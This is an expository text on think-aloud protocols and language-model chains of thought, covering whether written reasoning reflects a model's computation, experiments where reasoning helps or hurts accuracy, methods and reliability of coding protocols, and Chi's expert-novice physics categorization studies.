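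The text contains the intermediate results the model wrote down and the outcome of any random choice between possible next words. The small calculations inside each step stay in the activations, as do the probabilities of the words the software didn't choose and whatever made the chosen word likely. Some of this may be impossible to put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that models that handle both text and pictures can accurately draw some things they cannot describe from memory.

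Levy and colleagues call the text "externalized computational state" and argue that people mistake it for an explanation. They use the example of the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 to get 42. But the list doesn't show that the program multiplies those numbers in pairs and adds the products (14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14). Another program might write down only every other number and recalculate the rest. A third might add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. It would still calculate the sequence correctly, but its notes would show 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who read them literally would be wrong about every number.

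These programs show what is possible but don't establish what language models do. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that learning from vast amounts of human writing may make models tend to use words in roughly their ordinary senses. Testing is needed to tell whether a particular model does so.

### Models with and without their reasoning text

Comparing a model's answers with and without its chain of thought resembles a test for reactivity in people, where a difference means that the protocol may not represent normal thinking. For a model, a difference shows that the text is part of how it reaches its answers, even when the text makes them worse.

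A silent control is hard to arrange. Many recent models let the user switch thinking off, but they may still reason in the visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found language associated with checking and reconsidering in Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off, but none in the answers of an older model without a thinking mode. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) concludes that when developers train a model with thinking off, much of its improvement comes from habits carried over from the thinking mode. Even the older model wrote hundreds of tokens per mathematics problem. A stricter control makes the model give its answer as the very next token.

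Language models don't always need to write out their reasoning to solve a problem. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) compared chains of thought to a person's use of a notebook, and found that writing them helped ChatGPT models with trick questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. But the models still solved most of the questions when told to give the shortest possible answer.

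Sometimes the text does harm. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks on which verbal thinking makes people worse and gave versions of them to the leading models of the time. Three produced large losses:

- **Hidden grammars.** The model saw 15 strings of letters that followed an unstated pattern and had to say whether a new string belonged. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when answering directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought, where guessing would give 50%.
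- **Faces.** The model had to find a second picture of the same person among similar faces. All six models scored lower with a chain, although for one of them the drop could have been chance. GPT-4o fell from 64% to 51.2%.
- **Rules with exceptions.** The model learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds. An obvious feature gave the right label for eight of them, while the licence plate identified every vehicle. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn them all directly and 12.5 with a chain.

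The vehicle task shows the cause most clearly. When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought, its score stuck at about eight out of ten, which is what it would get by following the obvious rule. People asked to explain the labels make a similar mistake. When the prompt told the model to match licence plates, writing a chain of thought no longer lowered its score, so it could still do the task while writing. Without that instruction, writing had led it to look for a general rule when it needed to remember individual cases.

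The other three tasks showed no consistent loss, because people and models differ in ways that matter to each task. People choosing among apartments after seeing dozens of facts can't hold them all in mind, but the facts stay in a model's context. Most people in the study on spotting contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models are trained on a lot of it, and GPT-4o improved from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of these problems when it used a chain of thought. On the last task, which involved tilting glasses of water, people do better by imagining the movement. Models probably can't do that, and the chain of thought made no reliable difference.

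A fall in human performance is therefore only a useful hint about where chain-of-thought reasoning might hurt a model's performance. The largest drop that Liu and colleagues reported, 36.3 points on the grammar task, came from comparing OpenAI's o1-preview with GPT-4o. These are different models, so the reasoning text may not explain the whole gap.

### What happens after a model writes a false sentence

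In a cleaner and much more recent experiment, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) tested 15 vision-language models with public weights and six closed ones on questions about position and depth, such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. In the direct condition, Zhang read off the model's preferred answer immediately after the question. In the second condition, the model first wrote a short chain of thought. The third replaced the chain with neutral filler of the same length to check whether extra text alone would change the answer.

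Across eight open models and 2,850 questions, filler changed accuracy by no more than 2.3 points when Zhang separated it from the answer. Real chains of thought significantly lowered the accuracy of six models, by up to 9.2 points, and raised that of one. Some of this loss came from a set of drawings in which the front shape was always larger. Without that set, real chains significantly lowered the accuracy of three models and raised that of one.

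Zhang then showed that models' answers could depend almost entirely on their written reasoning. He used photographs in which one object was to the left of another, so that mirroring a photograph reversed the correct answer. If a model always followed the picture, mirroring would change its rate of giving the original answer by 100 points. When seven models answered directly, the change averaged 69.6 points. When each model had both the picture and its own earlier reasoning, with the conclusion removed, the change averaged 3.4 points.

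Zhang notes the obvious resemblance to verbal overshadowing, but the mechanism may differ. Describing a robber might disturb a person's memory of his face, whereas in three of the models Zhang could still recover the true depth order from the activations at the point where the text stated the false one. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) suggests another explanation, that models attend to an image less as their reasoning continues. Showing the image again partly helped in that study, but recovered at most 0.8 points in Zhang's. Both explanations could be right, since Zhang looked only at short chains of reasoning.

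Writing also changed which visual cues the models used. When answering directly, many tended to pick the lower shape in the picture as the closer one. This cue often works in photographs but was useless in a set of drawings that Zhang had balanced for height. Writing reduced the reliance on height in all 13 open models he tested. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the influence of height fell by 42.5 points while accuracy on those drawings changed by only 1.6, so comparing accuracy alone would have suggested that writing had hardly affected the model.

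The strongest closed models did not lose accuracy. When Zhang swapped in a picture that contradicted what they had written, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon followed the new picture. At least the first two reasoned further before answering. Three other closed models, which Zhang ran with reasoning off, stuck to their text as the open models had. So a model that goes back and checks need not stick to what it wrote.

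### Where else the text helps or hurts

Chains of thought can also go wrong on purely verbal tasks. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on questions about what characters in a story believe or want. Reasoning models did better on one of three tests, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. On stories with beliefs about other people's beliefs, up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest.

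Either too much reasoning or a limit on output length could explain this result. Gong and colleagues limited most models' output to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in that range, so the limit may have cut off some of its answers. When the team stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of thinking and made it answer, its score on the hardest test rose from 0.481 to 0.706. It could have improved because it overthought less or because it had room left to answer.

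Other comparisons gave mixed results. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that thinking helped models plan in a simulated environment but lowered their success at precise actions such as alignment. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that, on tasks with individual letters such as recognising palindromes, one model did better with thinking off and another performed almost identically either way. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), impossible statistics barely reduced four models' inclination to trust a source, whether or not the models reasoned first.

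### Matching human reports to model outputs

The main kinds of human report each have a rough counterpart in what a model writes.

| Human report | Nearest model output | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud during a task | Chain of thought before the answer | The model relies on the text as memory |
| Report immediately after a task | Explanation after the answer | The model can reread its working, if the software has kept it |
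| Answer to a general question, such as "How did you do these tasks?" | Answer to a question about itself | In a new conversation, the model has no past attempts to recall |

A chain of thought is in some ways more like working through a problem on paper than like talking, and people don't generally assume that such notes include every thought. A chain of thought also often mixes calculation with explanation, whereas participants in think-aloud studies are told not to explain their thinking.

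The second match fails because people forget. In the experiment by Russo and colleagues, people who recalled their thoughts on Raven's matrices with only their answers as prompts made 4.6 statements per problem, compared with 17.7 for people thinking aloud. People who recalled their thoughts while looking at an addition problem again made 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 for people thinking aloud, which suggests that some were redoing the sum.

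If a model's whole chain of thought is still in the input when a user asks it to explain its reasoning, the network can recompute the activations it had while writing, no matter how much time has passed. But it may not use them in its explanation. It may just infer a plausible reason from the text, as an outsider could. Some chat systems delete the chain of thought before the user asks, which leaves the model with even less information.

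As with general questions, a model asked about itself may answer from what people have written about models or about thinking. Questions about oneself can also change a person's performance. Double and Birney describe experiments in which people rated their confidence after each item. Doing so improved the reasoning of self-assured people and worsened the reasoning of people with low self-confidence. The word "confident" seemed partly responsible, because the effect was weaker when the question used "likely" instead.

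Researchers can interrupt a model and compare the result with the same model uninterrupted, which they can't do with a person. They can copy the text at any point, ask a question in the copy, and let the original continue. Zhang did this after each sentence of a chain of reasoning to find where the model's preferred answer changed.

### Better evidence, or no report at all

If a model needs its text to solve a problem, the text might seem more trustworthy than human speech, because it has to contain something useful. A person can say one thing while thinking another and still get the right answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cite earlier work suggesting that chains of thought tend to be more faithful when the model needs them to perform well.

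Levy and colleagues conclude almost the opposite. Text that serves as memory exists to make the next step possible, and many different calculations could have led to the same words. If the text also had to describe those calculations, the best wording for one purpose might be poor for the other.

Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different parts of the process. When a model's later steps depend on a sentence it has written, the sentence is better evidence about those steps, but this dependence doesn't make it a report of the steps before it. Suppose a model writes that a hexagon is on top of another shape when it is underneath, and then answers accordingly. If changing the picture no longer changes the answer, the sentence is excellent evidence of what the answer was based on, but almost no evidence of why the model wrote "on top".

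Even this requires the words to mean roughly the same thing to the model as to the reader. They apparently did in Zhang's experiments. When he replaced the first claim about depth with a true one, five of six models answered more accurately than they had with no chain. That improvement would not be expected if the models were using the words as a private code.

How much the answer depends on the text also varies from sentence to sentence. Du and colleagues measured this by having a model continue from a given point in its reasoning 50 times, once with the next step included and once without, and comparing how often it reached its original answer:

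$$\text{effect of a step} = P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text with the step}) - P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{text before it}).$$

In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark, about the problem's set-up, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of one point, led it to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the influential steps from the text, did better than a simple baseline but far worse than the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Most of these experiments used small models with thinking off. Nearly every response to a hard competition problem contained at least one influential step, while responses to easier problems more often had none.

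## How a protocol is coded and turned into evidence

Before using a protocol as evidence for or against an account of someone's thinking, a researcher has to interpret each remark in it. The usual method is coding, in which readers sort every piece of the transcript into fixed categories, such as "makes a guess" or "checks a result". The researcher then compares the frequency and order of the categories with what a theory of the thinking predicts. Anyone with a favourite theory can find support for it in a long, rambling transcript, and most coding rules are meant to make that harder.

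### From recording to codes

Coding begins with cutting the transcript into segments of roughly a phrase each. Speakers tend to pause between phrases, and according to *The Think Aloud Method*, people who listen to the recording mostly agree on where to cut. They agree less when they have only the written text. A chain of thought has no pauses, so researchers usually cut it at sentence or paragraph breaks.

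The researcher should derive the categories from an analysis of the task before reading the protocols that will test the theory. One of the book's examples is a puzzle about a father, a mother and a son whose ages add up to 80, where each parent is twice as old as the son. A student could use algebra. If the son's age is $S$, each parent's age is $2S$, so $5S = 80$ and the son is 16. Another student could guess 20 for the son's age, which gives a total of 100, then 15, which gives 75, and then 16, which gives 80. For each step of each method, the researcher writes down what a student might say while doing it. The entry for guessing lists remarks such as "Maybe it is X" and "Let's try X".

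The researcher also has to predict what people will leave out. Someone who reads that Mary lost 5 marbles may recognise at once that the problem is about a change in quantity, and never say so. If the scheme marks that step as one people may not mention, its absence won't count against the theory. Psychologists rarely know enough to predict this without data, so they try the scheme on a few pilot protocols and revise it before coding the rest. The scheme also needs codes for silences and complaints, since a person who complains at every calculation is probably finding the calculations hard.

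Coders should have no stake in the result, know little about the purpose of the study, and see as little context as possible. If a student has been floundering and then says "the answer is 15", a coder will be inclined to call it another wild guess, while the same words from a methodical student look like the result of a calculation. Shuffling segments from different people reduces this bias, though some remarks make no sense on their own. Context biases coding most when the theory predicts an order of steps. A coder who labels a remark "checking" because it comes after a calculation has assumed the predicted order, so the coded data can't be used to test it.

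### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people apply the same scheme to the same segments and get different results, the codes depend on who did the coding. Researchers therefore have at least two people code a sample independently. Suppose they sort 100 segments into "states a principle" and "other":

| | Coder 2: principle | Coder 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: principle | 40 | 15 | 55 |
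| Coder 1: other | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 segments, but they would have agreed on many of them by luck. Coder 1 chose "principle" 55% of the time and Coder 2 chose it 50% of the time, so if they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on

$$p_e = 0.55 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.50 = 0.50$$

of the segments. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement, compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with this chance level:

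$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.50.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders were halfway between the two. *The Think Aloud Method* recommends revising the coding scheme if kappa is below about 0.70.

The correction matters most when one category is very common. If both coders put 99 of 100 segments in the same category and disagree about the last one, they agree 99% of the time, but their kappa is 0. Researchers should also leave out segments that anyone could code, such as people reading the problem aloud, because those segments make the coders look more reliable than they are on the hard ones.

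A high kappa can overstate how well coders agree independently. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how sixty language models behave when a user pushes them, three human coders initially reached only 0.46 on alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two people. The figure rose to 0.79 after the person who wrote the coding scheme ruled on their disagreements. The paper warns that the higher figure mostly shows how consistent that person's rulings were.

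### Testing rival accounts

Once the codes are reliable, the researcher can test which account of the thinking fits them best. If a person solves the puzzle about ages with algebra, the protocol should show them naming the unknowns, writing an equation and solving it. If they guess, it should show a number, a total, a comparison with 80 and then a new number. A protocol can depart from an account by including steps the account doesn't allow for, leaving out steps it predicts, or having the right steps in the wrong order.

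Ronald Hamel used this kind of comparison to study architects while they designed a play facility for children. One architect suggested a water tap, wondered whether children would rather have something to play with, thought of a tub, worried about the mess in winter and later sketched the tub anyway. In Hamel's model, architects cycle through analysing a problem, proposing a solution, carrying it out and evaluating it. He coded 12 protocols and found that the model allowed 2,818 of the 2,829 transitions between steps.

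That is a fit of 99.6%, but how much it means depends on what the model ruled out. A model that allows almost any step to follow any other will fit nearly every protocol, including those of people who think quite differently. It is more informative to compare two models that expect different things. Suppose that one expects people to check a guess immediately 80% of the time and the other expects it 20% of the time. If a person makes ten guesses and checks eight of them, and we treat the guesses as independent, the ratio of the probabilities is

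$$\frac{0.8^8 \times 0.2^2}{0.2^8 \times 0.8^2} = 4^6 = 4096$$

in favour of the first model. Both models allow everything the person did, so counting forbidden transitions would not have separated them.

### Automated coding of human protocols

Wurgaft and colleagues used a language model to turn thousands of attempts at the Game of 24 into graphs. Their scheme makes order easy to study. Each point in a graph is a set of numbers the player still has, and each line is an operation. A player who starts with 3, 4, 5 and 7 and says "five plus seven is twelve" moves to the point with 3, 4 and 12. If the player asks "Can I make 12?", the model adds a line running backwards from the goal to represent a subgoal. A program checked each graph for impossible moves and returned faulty graphs to the model for correction, up to five times.

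The scheme can't capture everything people said. A remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" names no numbers, so the graph can't represent it. The team also had to drop 1,240 of the 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant, even though software had reminded quiet players to keep talking. People who talk least may think differently from the rest, and a larger sample would not remove any resulting bias.

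One of their findings also depends on which model did the coding. Players set subgoals in only 9% of attempts, but they solved 65% of the problems on which they set exactly one, compared with 53% of those on which they set none. That result came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's graphs, and the patterns were weaker or not statistically significant when DeepSeek V3 or Llama 4 Maverick coded the same transcripts. Those two models made more errors, so Claude's version may well be better, but using only one coder would have hidden the disagreement.

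Other researchers have skipped categories and tested whether transcripts help predict what people do. In *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, language models that used the transcripts predicted people's choices between risky options better than standard cognitive models and neural networks did. The method also transferred to new people after only a few examples. But a transcript can predict a choice without explaining it, as when someone says "I'll take the safe one" just before choosing.

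Xie and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their later study of 72 people. Their language model read transcripts while writing small programs to describe each person, but the finished programs predicted choices from the gambles alone. Each person made 19 choices, and the researchers held back ten of these to score the programs. The search for better programs used those scores to decide which program to improve next, so the scores probably overstate the fit, but this was equally true with and without the transcripts.

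When the transcripts changed which type of program fitted a person best, the most common change was away from programs that compute a value for each gamble and directly compare the two values, and towards programs that first transform and combine the parts of each gamble. Xie and colleagues consider these different mechanisms, but the two seem closely related, and some of the difference may come from how the language model happened to write the program.

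### Coding what models write

Researchers have applied coding schemes designed for human protocols to chains of thought. Alan Schoenfeld, a specialist in mathematics education, built his categories from hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. In *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied these categories to DeepSeek-R1's answers to 38 questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. Trained coders labelled 3,087 sentences as reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying or monitoring. Monitoring covers remarks such as "But wait, hold on."

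The team adjusted the scheme because DeepSeek-R1 may spend several paragraphs checking one answer, and those paragraphs can include plans for the check, calculations and hesitation. They coded paragraphs and sentences separately, so that a sentence could count as planning inside a longer stretch of verification. They found that planning often led to implementing, and took this pattern as a sign of strong alignment with human behaviour. That conclusion is too strong, because they coded no human protocols for comparison, and a textbook solution would show the same pattern. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) extends the approach to a range of models with automatic coding.

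The results also depend on which text the researcher codes. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) compares models' internal reasoning with the solutions they then present, coding the steps in both with categories that teachers use to classify learning goals. Evaluation made up 18.8% of the steps in the reasoning but only 5.4% in the solutions. A researcher who coded only the solutions might conclude that the models rarely evaluate their work.

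The largest comparison with people comes from Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They drew up 28 categories in four groups:

- properties of sound reasoning, such as logical coherence
- control over one's own thinking, such as setting goals and judging progress
- ways of organising knowledge, such as by cause or in a hierarchy
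- operations, such as verifying a step or working backwards.

GPT-4.1 scored each category in each text as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2). The full collection has 192,212 reasoning texts, mostly from 16 language models. To allow a direct comparison, 236 people thought aloud while working on a set of 30 problems, producing 1,346 usable transcripts, and 15 models produced 450 texts on the same problems. Some of the problems were story problems with a definite answer, some were open-ended case analyses, and the rest asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, for example in a friendship where one person is slow to reply to messages.

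Longer texts contain more of everything, so the team adjusted the scores for length. After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 categories were still more common in the models' texts. The table shows some of the average scores and how much each changed from story problems to case analyses.

| Category | People | Models | Change in people | Change in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting steps in order | 1.09 | 1.82 | −0.49 | −0.41 |
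| Verifying steps | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Managing goals | 0.79 | 1.21 | +0.08 | −0.38 |
| Assessing one's own knowledge | 0.86 | 0.80 | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Noticing the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 | +0.66 | +0.79 |

On the open-ended problems, the models wrote much less about checking, whereas people changed little. Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learned to check from training on problems with verifiable answers. That is plausible, but a case analysis also has fewer calculations to check.

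The most important finding for a reader of chains of thought is that coherence differed more between right and wrong answers in people than in models. People's average score for logical coherence was 1.81 when their answer was right and 1.02 when it was wrong, while the gap for models was only about 0.18. An incoherent human protocol is therefore a useful warning that the answer is wrong, but a model's text usually stays coherent either way.

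Several things weaken the comparison. People spoke while models wrote, and the team points out that people leave practised steps unsaid. GPT-4.1 also judged whether the answers were right, so it might have given a rambling transcript a lower coherence score and been less likely to mark its answer correct. Two people coded a pilot set of human transcripts to help develop the instructions for GPT-4.1, but the paper reports no agreement figure for the main coding. Its only agreement figure, a moderate 0.593, is for a separate survey of research papers.

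The results also changed with the data. According to the paper's original abstract, which drew on 54 human transcripts, people nest ideas hierarchically while models rely on shallow forward steps. In the larger comparison, hierarchical organisation scored 0.34 in people and 0.90 in models. The problems also changed between versions, so the two results may not strictly conflict, but 54 transcripts were clearly too few to support such a general claim.

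### When models imitate students

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* describes a different comparison, in which a model tries to continue a student's protocol. Ten students made 630 remarks while working through chemistry problems with tutoring software. GPT-4.1 had to write a student's next remark, given either the previous remark alone or that remark with the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback. After one student said only "Two atoms", the model began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through the whole problem.

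The researchers compared these remarks using software rather than coding them by hand. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and similarity is measured on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The imitations scored only 0.16 against what students actually said next, or 0.19 with the extra information. They also followed on from the preceding material much more closely than the students' own remarks did, by 0.22 with the short context and 0.44 with the long one. Long answers that restate the problem tend to score high on this measure, so verbosity may explain some of the apparent coherence.

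GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it predicted 69%, and 83% when it had more information. Its estimates barely distinguished the steps students would get right from those they would get wrong. A smaller open model, WizardLM-2, had similar faults.

The prompts were deliberately minimal, and better instructions or training on real protocols might produce better imitations. The study also provides little evidence about the models' own reasoning, because a model can solve a problem well and still imitate a struggling student poorly. It does show that researchers can't simply substitute a model's imitation for a real novice's protocol.

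### Codes describe the text

Even a kappa of 1 would show only that the coders agreed on how to classify the words. The solver in the drying puzzle who remembered the stock answer still wrote that evaporation proceeds independently on each garment. Every coder would correctly put that sentence under "states a principle", even though the solver hadn't used the principle to reach the answer.

Ericsson and Simon's theory helps explain why people's remarks during a task should reflect what they are attending to. Researchers can also check the codes against the person's moves and timing. There is no comparably well-tested theory for chains of thought. When a model writes "Let me double-check", the code "verifying" records that the text contains the language of checking, but the check may not have affected the model's answer. To find out, a researcher could change the result of the check and see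 whether the answer changes, a test that Kargupta and colleagues propose for each of their categories.

Kargupta and colleagues identified the sequences of categories that went with correct answers, turned them into written advice and put the advice before new problems. The five strongest models gained 5.3 percentage points on average, and the five weakest lost 3.6. So instructions built from the codes can affect how well a model does, but the experiment doesn't show that the particular sequence was responsible. To show that, they would need to compare it with equally detailed advice in a different order.

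### When a language model does the coding

Language models vary a lot as coders. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), the best of four fairly small models reached a kappa of only 0.50 with a human coder on 199 items in nine categories. The six model coders in *Conduct Under Pressure* reached kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 against the author's own labels on transcripts not used in the examples. The paper attributes this agreement more to the detailed codebook than to the models' general ability. But the models had learned to apply one person's definitions, which could be consistently wrong.

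The same figure for agreement can hide very different kinds of error. In the study of DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 matched the human labels on 80.5% of a test sample, with a kappa of 0.764, which passes the usual threshold. But its mistakes leaned in one direction. It often labelled analysis or calculation as verification, so it put about 28% of the sentences in that category, where the human coders had put about 20%. (Agreement over all the hand-coded sentences was lower, at 68.1%.)

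Consistent bias in coding can create a false difference between two groups, whereas random mistakes tend to obscure a real one. If GPT-4.1 overcounted checking in models' tidy prose but not in people's halting speech, a researcher would find that models check their work more often than people do, even if both checked equally often. Adding a second language model as a coder may not reveal the problem, since both models may have learned similar biases from similar text.

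*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) estimates, from a large set of replications, that using models' labels in place of human ones leads to wrong statistical conclusions in 31% to 50% of cases. Researchers can also choose, knowingly or not, the model and prompt that give the result they hoped for. The paper suggests reporting results across all reasonable choices of both. When a study compares people with models, it would also help to have humans code a random sample from each group, blind to the source as far as the style allows, and to report which categories the coding model confuses in each group.

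## How experts and novices represent problems

Coding classifies what people say while they solve a problem. Researchers can also give people a task whose result depends on how they represent problems, such as sorting them into groups. Someone guided by wording would group the question about drying shirts with the one about ironing them, while someone guided by structure might group the ironing question with one about a single cashier serving a queue, because in both cases the jobs must be done one at a time.

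Michelene Chi's group at the University of Pittsburgh used tasks like this to compare experts and novices in physics. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) describes four studies, the first of which became famous.

### Sorting problems by how to solve them

In Study One, the experts were eight doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems, on separate cards, into groups based on how they would solve them. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

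| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of groups | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Problems in each person's four largest groups | 80% | 74% |
| Time for the first sort | 18 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time for the second sort | 4.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |

The second sorts closely matched the first in both groups, so the novices had a consistent system too, but it differed from the experts' system. One card described a block sliding up a slope. Seven of the eight novices paired it with another problem about a block on a slope. Six of the eight experts paired it with a problem about a spring that pushes a block across a table, because the solver can treat both as problems about energy.

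In the spring problem, a 2-kilogram block compresses a spring of stiffness 200 newtons per metre by 15 centimetres, then slides 60 centimetres after release before friction stops it. The spring stores ½ × 200 × 0.15² = 2.25 joules. Friction removes $\mu$ × 2 × 9.8 × 0.6 = 11.76$\mu$ joules, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction, so $\mu$ is about 0.19. The problem of the block on the slope can be solved in a similar way, by tracking energy, except that some of the energy goes into raising the block.

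The names people gave their groups showed a similar difference. Eight experts and eight novices each sorted 24 cards, so each side made 192 placements. The experts put 99 of theirs in groups named after Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), energy principles or momentum principles. In the published table of the novices' groups, Newton's second law appears only in the name "work plus second law", which the researchers filed under "work", and no name refers to energy conservation. The novices' common names included "springs" and "inclined planes". But their largest category by far was "angular motion", with 39 placements, and six of the eight experts also used that name.

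Chi and colleagues suggested that the experts took longer because they analysed each problem more deeply. The evidence for this is shaky because a companion chapter from the same group, Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), *Expertise in Problem Solving*, gives much closer times for what appears to be the same experiment. With one outlier excluded, experts took about 40 seconds per problem and novices 37, compared with 45 and 30 in the first report.

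### Crossing objects with laws

Textbook problems about springs often involve energy, so someone who groups spring problems together might be sorting by either the object or the law. For Study Two, Chi's team put together 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied more or less independently. Two of them share a setup in which a man of mass $M_1$ lowers himself from a height $X$ on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block of mass $M_2$. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one problem and the man's speed when he hits the ground in the other.

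For the tension, the solver applies Newton's second law to the man and to the block, which gives

$$T = \frac{2M_1M_2\,g}{M_1+M_2}.$$

For the speed, it is simplest to equate the energy released as the man descends and the block rises with their energy of motion:

$$(M_1-M_2)\,gX = \tfrac{1}{2}(M_1+M_2)\,v^2.$$

Chi's group predicted that novices would put such problems together and experts would separate them. The published examples show only four sorters, so Study Two is really a set of case studies:

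- A novice grouped by objects, with names such as "spring" and "inclined plane". He did have a group called "Conservation of Energy", but he put two problems there because they mentioned energy, and both were mainly about momentum.
- A fourth-year physics student used laws and objects together. He had three separate groups of force problems, for pulleys, springs and slopes.
- A graduate student used three laws, but put four problems under a different law from the one the researchers had chosen.
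- A professor differed from the researchers on one problem.

The researchers also used the professor's sort to validate their own classification. But he had already spent a lot of time thinking about how to solve the same problems for Study Four, so his sort doesn't show what an expert sees at first glance.

### A score for one person's sort

A crossed set of problems makes it possible to score a sort without relying on the names people give their groups. Take eight problems, with two objects (spring and pulley), two laws (force and energy) and two problems for each combination. Eight problems form 28 pairs. Of these, 4 share both the object and the law, 8 share only the law, 8 share only the object and 8 share neither. The score is

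$$S = \frac{(\text{law-only pairs grouped together}) - (\text{object-only pairs grouped together})}{8}.$$

| How the person sorts | Law-only pairs together | Object-only pairs together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By law | 8 | 0 | +1 |
| By object | 0 | 8 | −1 |
| By each combination of object and law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything in one pile | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Energy problems together, force problems split by object | 4 | 0 | +0.5 |

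A score of 0 could come from someone who noticed both the object and the law, or from someone who noticed neither and made one big pile. Reporting the two counts separately, along with how many of the other pairs the person grouped, would distinguish these cases.

A perfect score can also come from luck. Eight problems can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and only one of them is by law, so a person who split the cards into two such groups at random would score +1 about 3% of the time. Among 100 people sorting this way, about three would look like experts. Using more problems would make a perfect score by luck less likely.

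The score also depends on the researcher assigning each problem to the right law, which isn't always clear. A solver can also find the man's speed by first using Newton's second law to work out his acceleration. When two laws would work, Chi's group chose the one that gave the simplest or most elegant solution. Someone who prefers the other method could lose points without misunderstanding anything.

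### What a category brings to mind

Sorting shows which problems people group together but not what they know about each group. In Study Three, two graduate students and two novices were given 20 category names, such as "inclined plane", and had three minutes per name to say everything they could about problems in that category and how to solve them.

Chi's group diagrammed the answer of a novice who knew a lot about slopes. He mentioned the angle, the block's mass and height, and whether there was friction, and brought up conservation of energy only at the end. One of the experts began with the laws that might apply and the conditions for using them, then described the same physical details.

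The researchers compared the answers by rewriting them as rules, each with a condition and an action. One expert's rules included "if the plane is smooth, use conservation of mechanical energy". A typical novice rule was "if the plane has friction, determine the coefficients", which names a quantity to find but no way of solving the problem. Across all 20 category names, 19 of the experts' 43 statements about conservation of energy were about when it applies, compared with 1 of the novices' 35. Counts from four people are weak evidence about experts and novices in general, but they suggest that a person can know that energy is relevant to slopes without knowing when to use it.

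In Study Four, two physicists who had often taught mechanics and two students with A grades thought aloud about the "basic approach" they would take to each of the 20 crossed problems. The physicists nearly always named a law and seemed to disagree on only three problems. The students either described problem-solving in general terms, such as looking for formulas that relate things, or went straight to specific equations.

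One problem asked how far a spring is compressed when a block of mass $M$ falls on it from a height $X$. One physicist suggested conservation of energy early in her reading, then used the rest of the problem to check that it applied. If the spring has stiffness $k$ and its greatest compression is $s$, energy conservation gives

$$Mg(X+s) = \tfrac{1}{2}ks^2.$$

A student thought of gravity, which gave $F = Mg$, and of springs, which gave $F = kx$ apart from the sign. Both contained $F$, so he set them equal. This gives $s = Mg/k$, which is the compression once the block has come to rest and doesn't depend on the height of the fall. For a 1-kilogram block falling 1 metre onto a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, his method gives about 1 centimetre, while the correct answer is about 15 centimetres.

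The physicist also reacted to surface wording. Chi's group thought that "dropped" and "height X" had made her think of energy, and on average she first named a possible law after reading 20% of a problem. An expert's first idea can come from a few familiar words, much like the stock answer of the solver who had seen the riddle about shirts before. But the physicist then checked that the problem had a clear "before" and "after" and that friction took away no energy. A fast answer of this kind isn't necessarily shallow, so a researcher needs to know whether the solver would have abandoned the idea if those conditions had not been met.

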